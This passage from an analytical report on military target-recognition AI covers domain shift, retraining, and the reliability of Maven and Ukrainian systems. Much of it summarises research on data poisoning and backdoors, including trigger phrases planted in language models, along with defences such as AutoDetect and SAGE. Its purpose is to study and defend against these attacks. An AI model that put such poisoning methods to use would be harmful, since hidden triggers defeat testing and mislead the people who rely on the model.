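| Real labelled infrared images from the new collection | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Greyscale photographs contain no information about heat, yet on the similar collection they closed half the gap to real infrared images. Much of the loss must therefore have come from changes in viewpoint, surroundings and vehicle size. All five collections used the same range of infrared wavelengths, so switching to a different kind of thermal camera could cause larger losses than those measured.

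Detectors trained on ordinary aerial images have the same problem. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon et al., 2025) lists changes in resolution, light, camera angle, road layout and vehicle type among the causes of lower performance. The US Army Research Laboratory collaborated on the paper.

Even moderate fog can make a drone detector much less accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to video of drones filmed from the ground. A detector trained on clear footage lost 96% of its mean average precision between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. Training on both clear and foggy images improved detection at every fog level but lowered accuracy in clear air by 9.1%, and the detector still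 failed in extreme fog. Cleaning up the images before detection seems to work less well than training on bad-weather data, which earlier comparisons generally favoured, according to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026).

An enemy can change the appearance of its vehicles on purpose. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), by another TNO team, describes detectors trained on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. The detectors did substantially worse on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage. Most of these photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The team then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, which raised mean average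 precision by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for nets. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder to imitate, and the gain was only 4.4 points even after the team adapted the editing model with real examples. The photographs were taken at ground level, so the results are only indirect evidence about caged tanks seen from a drone.

Russia has tried paint as a cheaper disguise. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, June 2026) reported that Russian military vehicles in Ukraine had appeared in vivid stripes like the dazzle paint on First World War ships. In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the vehicles "no longer look, to the AI classifier, like the images it was trained on".

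It is unclear how well the stripes work, and none of these reports gives a detection rate for striped trucks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, relays the argument that a paint pattern wouldn't affect thermal cameras. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analyst at the London think tank says more cautiously that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also hides heat.

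### Can frequent retraining keep up?

Supporters of training on operational data can reasonably argue that it helps models keep up with such changes. If the enemy repaints its trucks, crews will film the new paint within days, and the next model can be trained on that footage. Ukraine's shared platform suits this approach because the ministry can add new frames for every developer at once.

The infrared experiment supports this reply. Adding only 1,028 training images from the low-flying collection roughly doubled the detector's score on that collection, from 25.6 to 52.3. Performance on the original collections didn't suffer, because Eker and colleagues mixed the new images with the old ones. But they had also checked every label by hand, added missing boxes and masked areas they couldn't label reliably, so the experiment shows the value of fresh data that has been curated.

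The time an update takes also limits how much retraining can help. If the enemy changes its appearance every *T* days, and it takes *L* days to collect footage, label it, train and test a model, and load it onto the drones, the model is up to date for a share 1 − *L*/*T* of the time, provided *L* is shorter than *T*. With a new paint scheme every 60 days, the model is current two thirds of the time if an update takes 20 days, and never if it takes 60. Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly, but also says that retraining would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the enemy could change the pattern again. Paint also costs less than a labelled dataset, and Ukraine lengthens *L* when it deliberately delays the release of footage to protect its troops.

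Testing is the easiest part of *L* to cut, but a retrained model can have new faults. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) want assessors to check before fielding whether a military AI system can be retrained as enemies adapt. They also call for continued monitoring after fielding, since retraining can change how a model performs.

New footage arrives without labels, and the old model is poorly suited to labeling it. Its confident mistakes can become labels in the next training set, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that correct answers given with low confidence may be discarded. Using a detector to choose which frames people will label can cause a similar problem, because it will tend to pass over the disguised vehicles that the next model most needs to learn from. Fang and colleagues offer a partial solution with weakly supervised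 training, which uses less detailed labels. On new aerial imagery, it beat training on the original data alone by 4% to 23%.

Fresh footage also covers some vehicles better than others. After the first snow, an archive will quickly gain winter images of common trucks and perhaps none of a rare missile launcher. If snow works like Shaya's depression angles, retraining on that footage would improve the average score but make the launcher more likely to be reported as a truck. Nobody seems to have tested this with seasons, but a developer can check for the problem by scoring each vehicle type separately after every update.

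At the start of a war, or on a new front, there may be no fresh footage to retrain on. Browne and Bailey give the example of a model trained mostly on desert having to work in jungle. Combat would eventually supply the missing images, but the forces in the first battles would have to rely on the old model. Before then, artificial camouflage like that made by Stein and colleagues can help if someone has guessed what the enemy will look like.

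## Can an adversary corrupt the training data?

An enemy can corrupt the images and labels used to train the next model, an attack called data poisoning. It can also interfere after training, for example by repainting a truck to change the input to a finished model.

### Who could touch the data?

An enemy's options depend on whether it controls the pictures, the labels or both.

| Route | Access the enemy needs | What it controls |
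|---|---|---|
| Staging scenes in front of a drone | No computer access, but some idea of where drones fly | Pictures; labels only if it fools the annotators |
| Open-source imagery | An ordinary account or website that developers collect from | Pictures, and any captions that developers copy |
| Outsourced labelling | A job at the contractor, or a stolen login | Mostly labels |
| Shared allied pool | An insider or a hijacked account at one member | Whatever that member can add or edit |
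| Captured or compromised system | Permission to write to the archive or to replace a model file | Potentially everything |

Any army can stage scenes, but staging gives it the least control. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a TNO study of poisoned military detectors, gives the example of an enemy that attaches patches to vehicles or buildings it expects drones to film. The enemy can't write the labels or make anyone use the footage. If Ukraine labels only about one frame for every 24 minutes of video, most staged scenes will never reach a model.

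Public imagery is easier for an adversary to reach. Liezenga and colleagues note that military developers increasingly rely on open datasets and pretrained models, because working without them is slow and sometimes impossible. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its about 400 million web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. Kostiv and colleagues collected their combat videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, where anyone can post.

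An enemy could also corrupt training data by infiltrating a labelling contractor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention this possible route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but add that few researchers have studied how practical it is. Infiltrating a contractor is more useful to an enemy if many developers use its labels. Hale (2026), for instance, reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence's footage from Ukraine is to be used to train AI for drone swarms.

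Shared data pools similarly concentrate the risk. A company with read-only access to Avengers Labs can't poison its data, but a crew that uploads footage or an annotator who labels it might, and the poisoned data could reach some 40 Ukrainian and British developers. Battlefield data varies so much in quality that a few odd frames might go unnoticed.

An enemy can use a captured drone or terminal to poison the data only if the archive still accepts its uploads. An enemy who breaks into a server may be able to corrupt the model without touching the data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that alter a trained model's weights directly, and pretrained models that pass hidden behaviour on to models built from them. A 2026 memorandum from INSS, an Israeli think tank, covers many of the same routes, including public datasets,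 the model supply chain, insiders and crowdsourced labelling.

### Lower accuracy, one blind spot or a hidden trigger

The crudest poisoning attacks lower a model's accuracy on every class, for example by changing labels at random. Others target a single class. An attacker might relabel an air defence system as a truck throughout the archive. If that system makes up 1% of the test images, a model that misses every one loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. Scoring each class separately would reveal the problem, provided the test labels are correct.

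A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. The trigger could be a mark on a vehicle's roof. The model might call a marked tank a truck or fail to report it, while working normally whenever the mark is absent.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label changes with backdoors on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. The table shows the results when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. "Backdoor success" is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

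| Data and classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, labels changed | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
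| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

Random label changes lowered the two linear classifiers' accuracy by five to seven points, a drop that a developer might notice. The backdoors usually lowered accuracy much less. With only 5% of the data poisoned, they succeeded at least 96.7% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. These conditions are easy for an attacker because the trigger looked identical in every image. On a real vehicle, its appearance would change with distance, light and viewing angle.

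### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor

If no test image contains the trigger, the test score measures only the model's accuracy on ordinary images, however reliably the backdoor works. If 5 images in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, the backdoor could lower the score by at most 0.05 percentage points. Testers can't add the trigger themselves because they don't know what it is.

The test can be even more misleading when its images come from the poisoned archive. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) added faint noise to the ground around vehicles in images from the radar collection MSTAR, using a different pattern for each of eight vehicle types. A model trained on these images scored 99.86% on test images with the same patterns but 82.18% on the original ones. The model trained on unaltered data had scored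 99.05%, so a developer who tested only on the altered archive would have preferred the poisoned model.

Scharf and colleagues altered every image, so the flaw they introduced is a planted version of the background problem, not a typical backdoor. They could see the flaw by measuring how much the model relied on each pixel. Their model was a *tensor network*, a type borrowed from quantum physics that allows this measurement without any test images. The usual neural networks can't be measured this directly.

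### Poisoning a military detector

Liezenga and colleagues tested whether poisoning would work on the kind of detector an army might use. Few suitable military datasets were available, so they built MilCivVeh, a set of 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a patch to some of the training images, changed the labels in those images to "military truck", and trained two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors. The next table gives the range of results across patch sizes. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

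| Training images altered | F1 on clean test images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94–95 | – |
| 20% (one detector only) | 88–92 | 5–10% |
| 30% | 77–86 | 17–39% |
| 40% | 62–77 | 35–52% |

The attack had to poison 40% of the training images to succeed even half the time, and this obviously damaged the detectors' ordinary performance. The detectors also often labelled unpatched vehicles as military trucks, sometimes more often than patched ones, so much of the apparent success seems to come from the wrong labels alone. Liezenga and colleagues call poisoning of object detectors currently "underdeveloped" and think that manual inspection or a correctly labelled test set could expose this attack.

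That is reassuring only about this one attack. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that poisoning about 0.9% of the training data created an effective backdoor in YOLOv3, one of the same two detectors, without harming its normal performance. The trigger was an arrangement of ordinary objects in the scene, so software that searches for patches would not find it.

AutoDetect, the defence that Liezenga and colleagues developed, does search for patches:

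1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on ordinary photographs.
2. Have it rebuild each suspect image, and measure the error in every small square. The network rebuilds unusual patterns badly.
3. Compare the worst square with the errors on a small set of images known to be clean. For MilCivVeh, 99 images were enough.
4. Flag the image if the error exceeds a chosen threshold.

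On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect rated a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best older method tested there reached 90%. AutoDetect could barely detect patches much smaller than the squares it measured. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches would do much harm, but patch size made no clear difference in their own attack tests.

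Half the images in the detection test had patches, which makes the task look easier than it would be in an archive where poisoned frames are rare. On a set of everyday photographs, AutoDetect was correct about 95% of the time. Suppose it misclassified 5% of both clean and poisoned frames in an archive of 5 million, of which 5,000 were poisoned. It would catch 4,750 of the poisoned frames but also flag about 250,000 clean ones. People would have to check about a twentieth of the archive.

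All the patches were added digitally, and most of the pictures were taken from the ground. The experiments did not test how a painted or printed patch would look in compressed video from a drone.

### How little poison is enough?

Poisoned examples can corrupt a model even when they make up a tiny fraction of the training data, because they all train the same behavior and the clean data doesn't contradict it. If a trigger appears only in poisoned examples, training on millions of clean ones does little to remove the model's response to it.

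Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how many planted documents it takes to corrupt a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset).

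If 250 examples were also enough to corrupt a detector trained on Ukraine's 5 million annotated frames, an enemy would need to alter one frame in 20,000. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough, and there are reasons to doubt it. A trigger phrase is the same string of characters every time, but a mark on a vehicle may be only a few pixels wide or hidden behind a branch. Detectors are also much smaller than these language models and are usually trained on each image many times, so counts of examples may not be comparable.

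Experiments on models that combine images and text suggest that the proportion of poisoned training data can affect whether a backdoor works. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three kinds of backdoor failed completely when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.

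However, these results don't quite refute the idea that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, whatever the size of the dataset. In a dataset of fixed size, a smaller share also means fewer poisoned examples, so the experiments can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number. The same applies to AutoDetect's 40%, because MilCivVeh is so small that 40% of it is fewer than 600 images. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the number of clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

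### Clean data can weaken a backdoor or strengthen it

An early defence was to train a suspect model a little longer on data the developer trusts. Truong, Jones and colleagues at Western Washington University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020). They planted backdoors in three image classifiers, then fine-tuned each on a set of clean images a quarter the size of the poisoned set. The backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 4% in one classifier, with no loss of accuracy, but only from 65% to 18% in another, which was tested on photographs of flowers. Strong triggers that covered the whole image sometimes survived.

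Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoors, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Abbasi and colleagues describe newer attacks designed to survive fine-tuning, so the 2020 figures probably understate the threat from a modern attacker.

Adding clean data *during* the original training can instead strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been poisoned, the network classified 9.8% of them as "7". Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number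 of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

The backdoor worked on patched digits from 0 to 4 with or without the clean digits in the training data, but adding the clean digits made it work on the other patched digits too. Without them, the network could learn to predict the label "7" from the digit, the patch or a combination. When the training data also included the same digits without the patch and with their correct labels, only the patch could account for the difference in labels.

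Clarke and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, the strength of the backdoor on a scale of 0 to 1 is

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)].

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the planted behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03. In a language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples, the planted behaviour was answering in German, and adding the clean examples raised its rate on prompts with the trigger from 0% to 72%.

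This is not a reason to avoid clean data, since a large archive already contains plenty of ordinary vehicles to contrast with the poisoned ones. The practical risk is that a force could train a trial model on a contractor's batch alone, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor when it trains on the batch and the archive together. The evidence so far comes from one small image network and two small language models, and nobody has tested a target-recognition system for the effect.

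### Finding the poisoned examples

Human inspectors catch crude label changes but miss most subtle alterations to the data. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators examined 16 kinds of poisoning. The annotators missed over 86% of the *clean-label* poisons, which are images with small alterations and correct labels.

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a few images that a forensic expert has verified. On CIFAR-10 it used 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate photo collection converts every image into a list of features. The program then compares each unverified image with the 22 and calculates

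poison score = (total weight of the verified poisons) / (total weight of all verified examples).

The weight of a verified example is exp(*τs*), where *s* is its similarity to the image being scored and *τ* controls how strongly the weighting favors the closest matches. Suppose *τ* is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.7 to all 20 clean examples. Each poison then has about 13.5 times the weight of a clean example, and the image scores 27/(27 + 20), or 57%, so SAGE discards it, as it does anything that scores 50% or more.

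| Test | Attack success before SAGE | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacks on one chosen image | 15–100% | 0–5% |
| CIFAR-10, four backdoors | 90–94% | 13–46% |
| Tiny ImageNet, attack on one chosen image | 30% | 10% |

In the CIFAR-10 attacks on a single image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and threw away no more than 2% of the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisons. It also left all four backdoors partly working. Another method cut the success rate of three of them to 10% or less, but discarded so much good data that the classifier's accuracy fell to around 50%.

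SAGE is difficult for an armed force to use because someone must already have found and confirmed two poisons. It is therefore better suited to cleaning up after poisoning is discovered than to detecting it in the first place. It also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones, and a careful attacker could vary them. Han and colleagues haven't tested SAGE against poisons varied in this way, and they warn that it may perform worse on images unlike ordinary photographs. Radar and thermal images are likely to be among these.

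The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE discarded roughly eight to ten times as many good images. For rare equipment, a force may struggle to find even two examples it can trust.

Provenance records list which crew filmed each file, who labelled it and who changed it later. A force that discovers a bad source can use them to remove everything from that source and retrain. OCHI, the Ukrainian system that gathers drone feeds, had more than 15,000 crews by late 2024, so dropping one would remove less than 0.01% of the footage on average. Without the records, the force would have to search the whole archive. It can also use a digital fingerprint of each file to detect changes made after upload. The same check on model files is one of the few defences against an attacker who changes the weights and leaves the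 data alone. Abbasi and colleagues call for audits of model files as well as datasets.

Records of where footage came from can't expose a staged scene, because the drone, the crew and the file are all genuine.

### Would an enemy bother?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military recognition model. Proposals and warnings have been published, but a proposal is weak evidence that anyone has done it. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* suggests that the United States could corrupt an adversary's training data so that its drones misidentify American equipment. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy.

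Sceptics can add that an army has simpler options. Paint, nets and inflatable decoys work as soon as they are in place, and some also fool human operators. Poisoning works only after the enemy has collected the false data, labelled it as the attacker hoped, trained a model on it and deployed that model. The attacker can't easily check whether it worked. Liezenga and colleagues found that success varied erratically with the attack's settings, and note that finding good ones would take trial and error that a real adversary presumably couldn't carry out.

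This is a strong argument against expecting elaborate backdoors from staged scenes. It applies less to insiders and shared data pools, where an attacker may control labels and reach dozens of developers at once. Poisoned frames also stay in the archive, so each later model can learn the backdoor again, whereas a truck painted to fool a model needs new paint whenever the defenders adapt. The lack of public cases is also hard to interpret, because a good backdoor leaves ordinary test scores unchanged and a force that found one would have strong reason to keep it secret.

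Decoys can also corrupt training data without anyone intending it. If annotators label a convincing inflatable launcher as a real one, the next model learns to report inflatable launchers as real. An army that puts out decoys to draw fire this month may also weaken the recognition software it faces next year.

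## How reliable have such systems been in the field?

The people who check a recognition system's alerts see all of these faults the same way, as a box on a screen that may or may not contain a target. Because targets are rare, most alerts can be false even when error rates look small.

### What a reviewer is up against

As an example with invented numbers, suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets. In conditions like those in its training data, the system has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the front moves and the weather worsens, recall falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate rises to 3%.

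| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reported | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Non-targets reported | 99 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Total alerts | 189 | 357 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 48% | 17% |

The system still ignores 97% of the non-targets, but five of every six alerts are now wrong. At ten seconds per alert, the first set takes about half an hour to check and the second takes nearly an hour. A reviewer who has only half an hour gets five seconds for each alert in the second set. Nothing on the screen shows that conditions have changed. If the reviewer is used to approving about half the alerts and continues to do so, at least 118 of about 178 approvals will be wrong.

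A careful reviewer does much better, but can't fully offset the change in conditions. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of real targets and rejects 90% of false ones. In familiar conditions, the reviewer makes 81 correct approvals and about 10 wrong ones. In changed conditions, the reviewer makes 54 correct approvals and 30 wrong ones. If a rushed reviewer rejects only 60% of the false alerts, there are still 54 correct approvals, but 119 wrong ones. The reviewer never sees the 40 targets that the system missed.

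Operators may trust such a system too much or too little. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, and think that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage it. They also point out that operators bypass systems they don't trust. When only 17% of alerts are real, a sensible operator might well start dismissing them unread, including those for the 60 real targets.

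Mistakes are also harder to catch when they look reasonable. Breaking Defense (2025) covered an exercise in which AI planning aids made subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, which take more expertise to spot than absurd ones. Reporting a howitzer as a tank is a similar error, because the bounding box is around a real military vehicle and only the label is wrong.

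In an older case, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Brookings recounts that an American Patriot air defence system identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew acted on that classification, firing in what it believed was self-defence, and killed both airmen. A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the system's autonomous operation. Patriot sorted radar tracks by criteria that engineers had set, so training data played no part, but the crew faced the same problem as someone checking a neural network's alerts. Crews without AI make such mistakes too, as when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

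### The Air Force's overconfident missile finder

The clearest public case of a training-data fault in a military recognition system is an experiment that the US Air Force disclosed in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in remarks reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. At first the system had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles, using another sensor that pointed almost straight down. It was right about 25% of the time on the new data.

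Simpson was more worried by the system's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Simpson said, blaming the people who had "fed it the wrong training data". If a force had hidden every answer below, say, 80% confidence to reduce its reviewers' workload, most of the wrong answers would still have reached them.

"Wrong" here seems to mean incomplete, since nothing in Simpson's account suggests that anyone had mislabelled the missiles. The training data lacked the view used in the test, and the result resembles the large losses that radar networks suffer when the depression angle changes. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the article, attributes such failures to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others. According to the article, armed forces may have many images from one view, such as overhead,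 but few from others, because those weren't useful on the battlefield. Unlike a car company, which can send out more cars to film pedestrians, armed forces can't easily collect more pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in the experiment, so the 25% accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them. Simpson did not say how many images were tested, give an exact score for the original conditions or define accuracy, which could mean the share of missiles found or the share of reports that were right. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but it came from a test, and no crew relied on the answers. Simpson did not consider the result a reason to give up on AI for finding targets. Someone could have predicted trouble before the test from a list of the viewing angles in the training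 data, but the list would not have supplied the missing images.

### What the figures for Project Maven measure

Project Maven has been in use much longer, and its published accuracy is lower than its reputation might suggest. The first version went to the Middle East in December 2017 to find objects in video from ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Air Force Times, summarising Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

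The early 80% figure covers one type of drone in one region, much like the footage the developers had trained the models on, while the later 60% figure probably covers a wider range of objects and places. The drop therefore doesn't show that the software got worse. Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. The figure for bad conditions agrees with the former official's account that Maven's models struggled over snow, but it has two possible explanations. The training data may have included too little bad weather, or cloud and snow may have hidden the objects so well that no amount of training would have helped. A score for human analysts on the same bad-weather images would help to separate the two, but no such comparison seems to be public. If analysts still found 80% of the objects, the images contained enough information and the models had failed to learn to use it.

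The benefit of pairing the machine with an analyst depends on how they divide the work. Suppose that the 60% and 84% figures are recall, and that the machine and the analyst make mistakes independently.

| Who looks at what | Targets found |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 60% |
| Analyst alone, all the footage | 84% |
| Both search all the footage, and either may report a target | 94% |
| Analyst checks only the machine's alerts | 50% |

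In the last row, the analyst can only remove targets, because the analyst never sees what the machine missed. In practice the errors surely aren't independent, since a blurred truck under a tree is hard for both the machine and the analyst to recognize, so the 94% is too optimistic. Checking alerts removes false alarms, which may well be worth losing some targets, but a commander who hears that "a human reviews everything" could easily assume that the review also catches what the machine missed.

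The argument for using Maven anyway is that analysts can't watch everything. If they have time for a tenth of the footage and find 84% of the targets in it, they find about 8% of all the targets. A machine with a 60% detection rate that covers all the footage finds far more. Trajectory Magazine adds that fatigue causes errors in long sessions of labelling and sorting imagery. The argument is strong when the alternative is footage that nobody watches, but weaker when analysts are already studying a particular site and the machine's list draws them away from it.

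Maven has also expanded beyond its original job. The name now usually refers to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, ranks targets and suggests weapons. The platform uses Anthropic's language model Claude, which helps rank targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Air Force Times. Accuracy at finding trucks in an image has little to do with how well this larger system ranks targets.

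The latest figures for Maven measure activity rather than accuracy. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. In March the deputy secretary of defence signed a memorandum that made Maven a programme of record and pushed all the services to adopt it by September. Bloomberg's 60% seems to be the latest public accuracy figure, but it may no longer apply because the software has presumably changed a good deal since.

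The pace alone doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on each target, because the work is divided among many people. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but twenty reviewers working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each. At 5,000 a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry cite from a book on Maven, they would have less than six minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who calls the time operators have to review targets "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Neither source gives a measured review time.

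Speed can also increase the number of mistakes even if the error rate falls. A force that makes 1,000 strikes and gets 2% of them wrong makes 20 mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but lets the force make 3,000 strikes, the force makes 30 mistakes.

### How well do Ukraine's drones find their targets?

Ukrainian developers and officials give different impressions of how reliable automatic targeting is. The defence ministry says its Avengers detector finds 70% of enemy targets in drone video. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

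These statements may both be true. The ministry's detector searches video for anything of interest, and a server can run a larger model than a cheap drone can. Matviyuk was talking about semi-autonomous drones, which have to pick out a target and track it. The ministry's figure may also count only the vehicles that annotators could see, and so omit the best-hidden ones. Neither source is independent, since the ministry wants to show that its data is valuable and Matviyuk's company sells drones. But Matviyuk had little commercial reason to play down the technology, so the lower figure is somewhat more believable as a description of performance at the front.

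Neither figure is a hit rate. To destroy a target, a drone has to reach the area, lock on to the target, stay locked on during the approach and strike it. If the odds of these steps were 70%, 50%, 90% and 80% (invented numbers), about one mission in four would succeed. Automatic guidance over the final stretch mainly helps with the last two steps, because it keeps working when jamming cuts the pilot's link. A test that begins after the pilot has locked on to a vehicle leaves out the first two steps and would give a success rate of 72%. A buyer therefore needs to know which step the supplier's success rate starts from and whether it leaves out drones that never arrived.

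Some claims about AI guidance concern navigation. An unnamed source told CNN, in comments carried by The Kyiv Independent, that drones with onboard satellite and terrain data could strike with "meters of precision" despite jamming, but gave no number of launches or hits. Those drones follow a flight plan prepared in advance, and their software matches the ground below to stored data, so its success is little evidence of whether a model can tell a howitzer from a truck.

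*Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) reports that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to process data and help Ukrainian forces identify Russian targets, many of which the Ukrainians then struck with artillery and rockets. This shows that the method was useful, but to judge its reliability, we would also need to know how many proposed targets were wrong or had left before the shells arrived. The Kyiv Independent describes Maven's results in Ukraine as mixed.

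Ukrainian companies seem to have adjusted to these limits. Every company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. That would also make it better suited to Iran's fixed military sites than to the Ukrainian front.

### Systems that nominate people

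RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that reports of AI's role in Iran quickly drew comparisons with Israel's use of it for targeting in Gaza. Israeli systems have nominated people as targets, which makes the training data harder to judge than pictures of vehicles. An expert can check whether a clear photograph shows a T-72, but whether someone is an "operative" depends on how the term is defined and on intelligence that may be wrong.

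An error rate for a system that identifies operatives means little without a definition of "operative". Suppose annotators apply the label to 1,000 people, of whom 700 are fighters and 300 are police officers, clerks or others who work for the same organisation. A model trained on these labels is then tested on data labelled in the same way, and 90% of the people it nominates are labelled operatives. If those people have the same mix as the training labels, 63% of all nominations are fighters and 27% are police officers, clerks or other employees, whom the test also counts as correct.

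It also matters whether the training set includes people whom analysts considered and rejected as targets. If a developer trains a model to distinguish approved targets from random residents, the task is easy, because most residents look nothing like a fighter in phone or travel records. The difficult cases are people such as a fighter's brother, a neighbour who borrowed a phone, or a taxi driver who often visits a base. Analysts may have reviewed many such people and rejected them as targets, but if the training set omits those decisions, the model has no examples to learn the difference from. Its false alarms will then fall mostly on people close to fighters, and a test against random residents won't reveal the problem.

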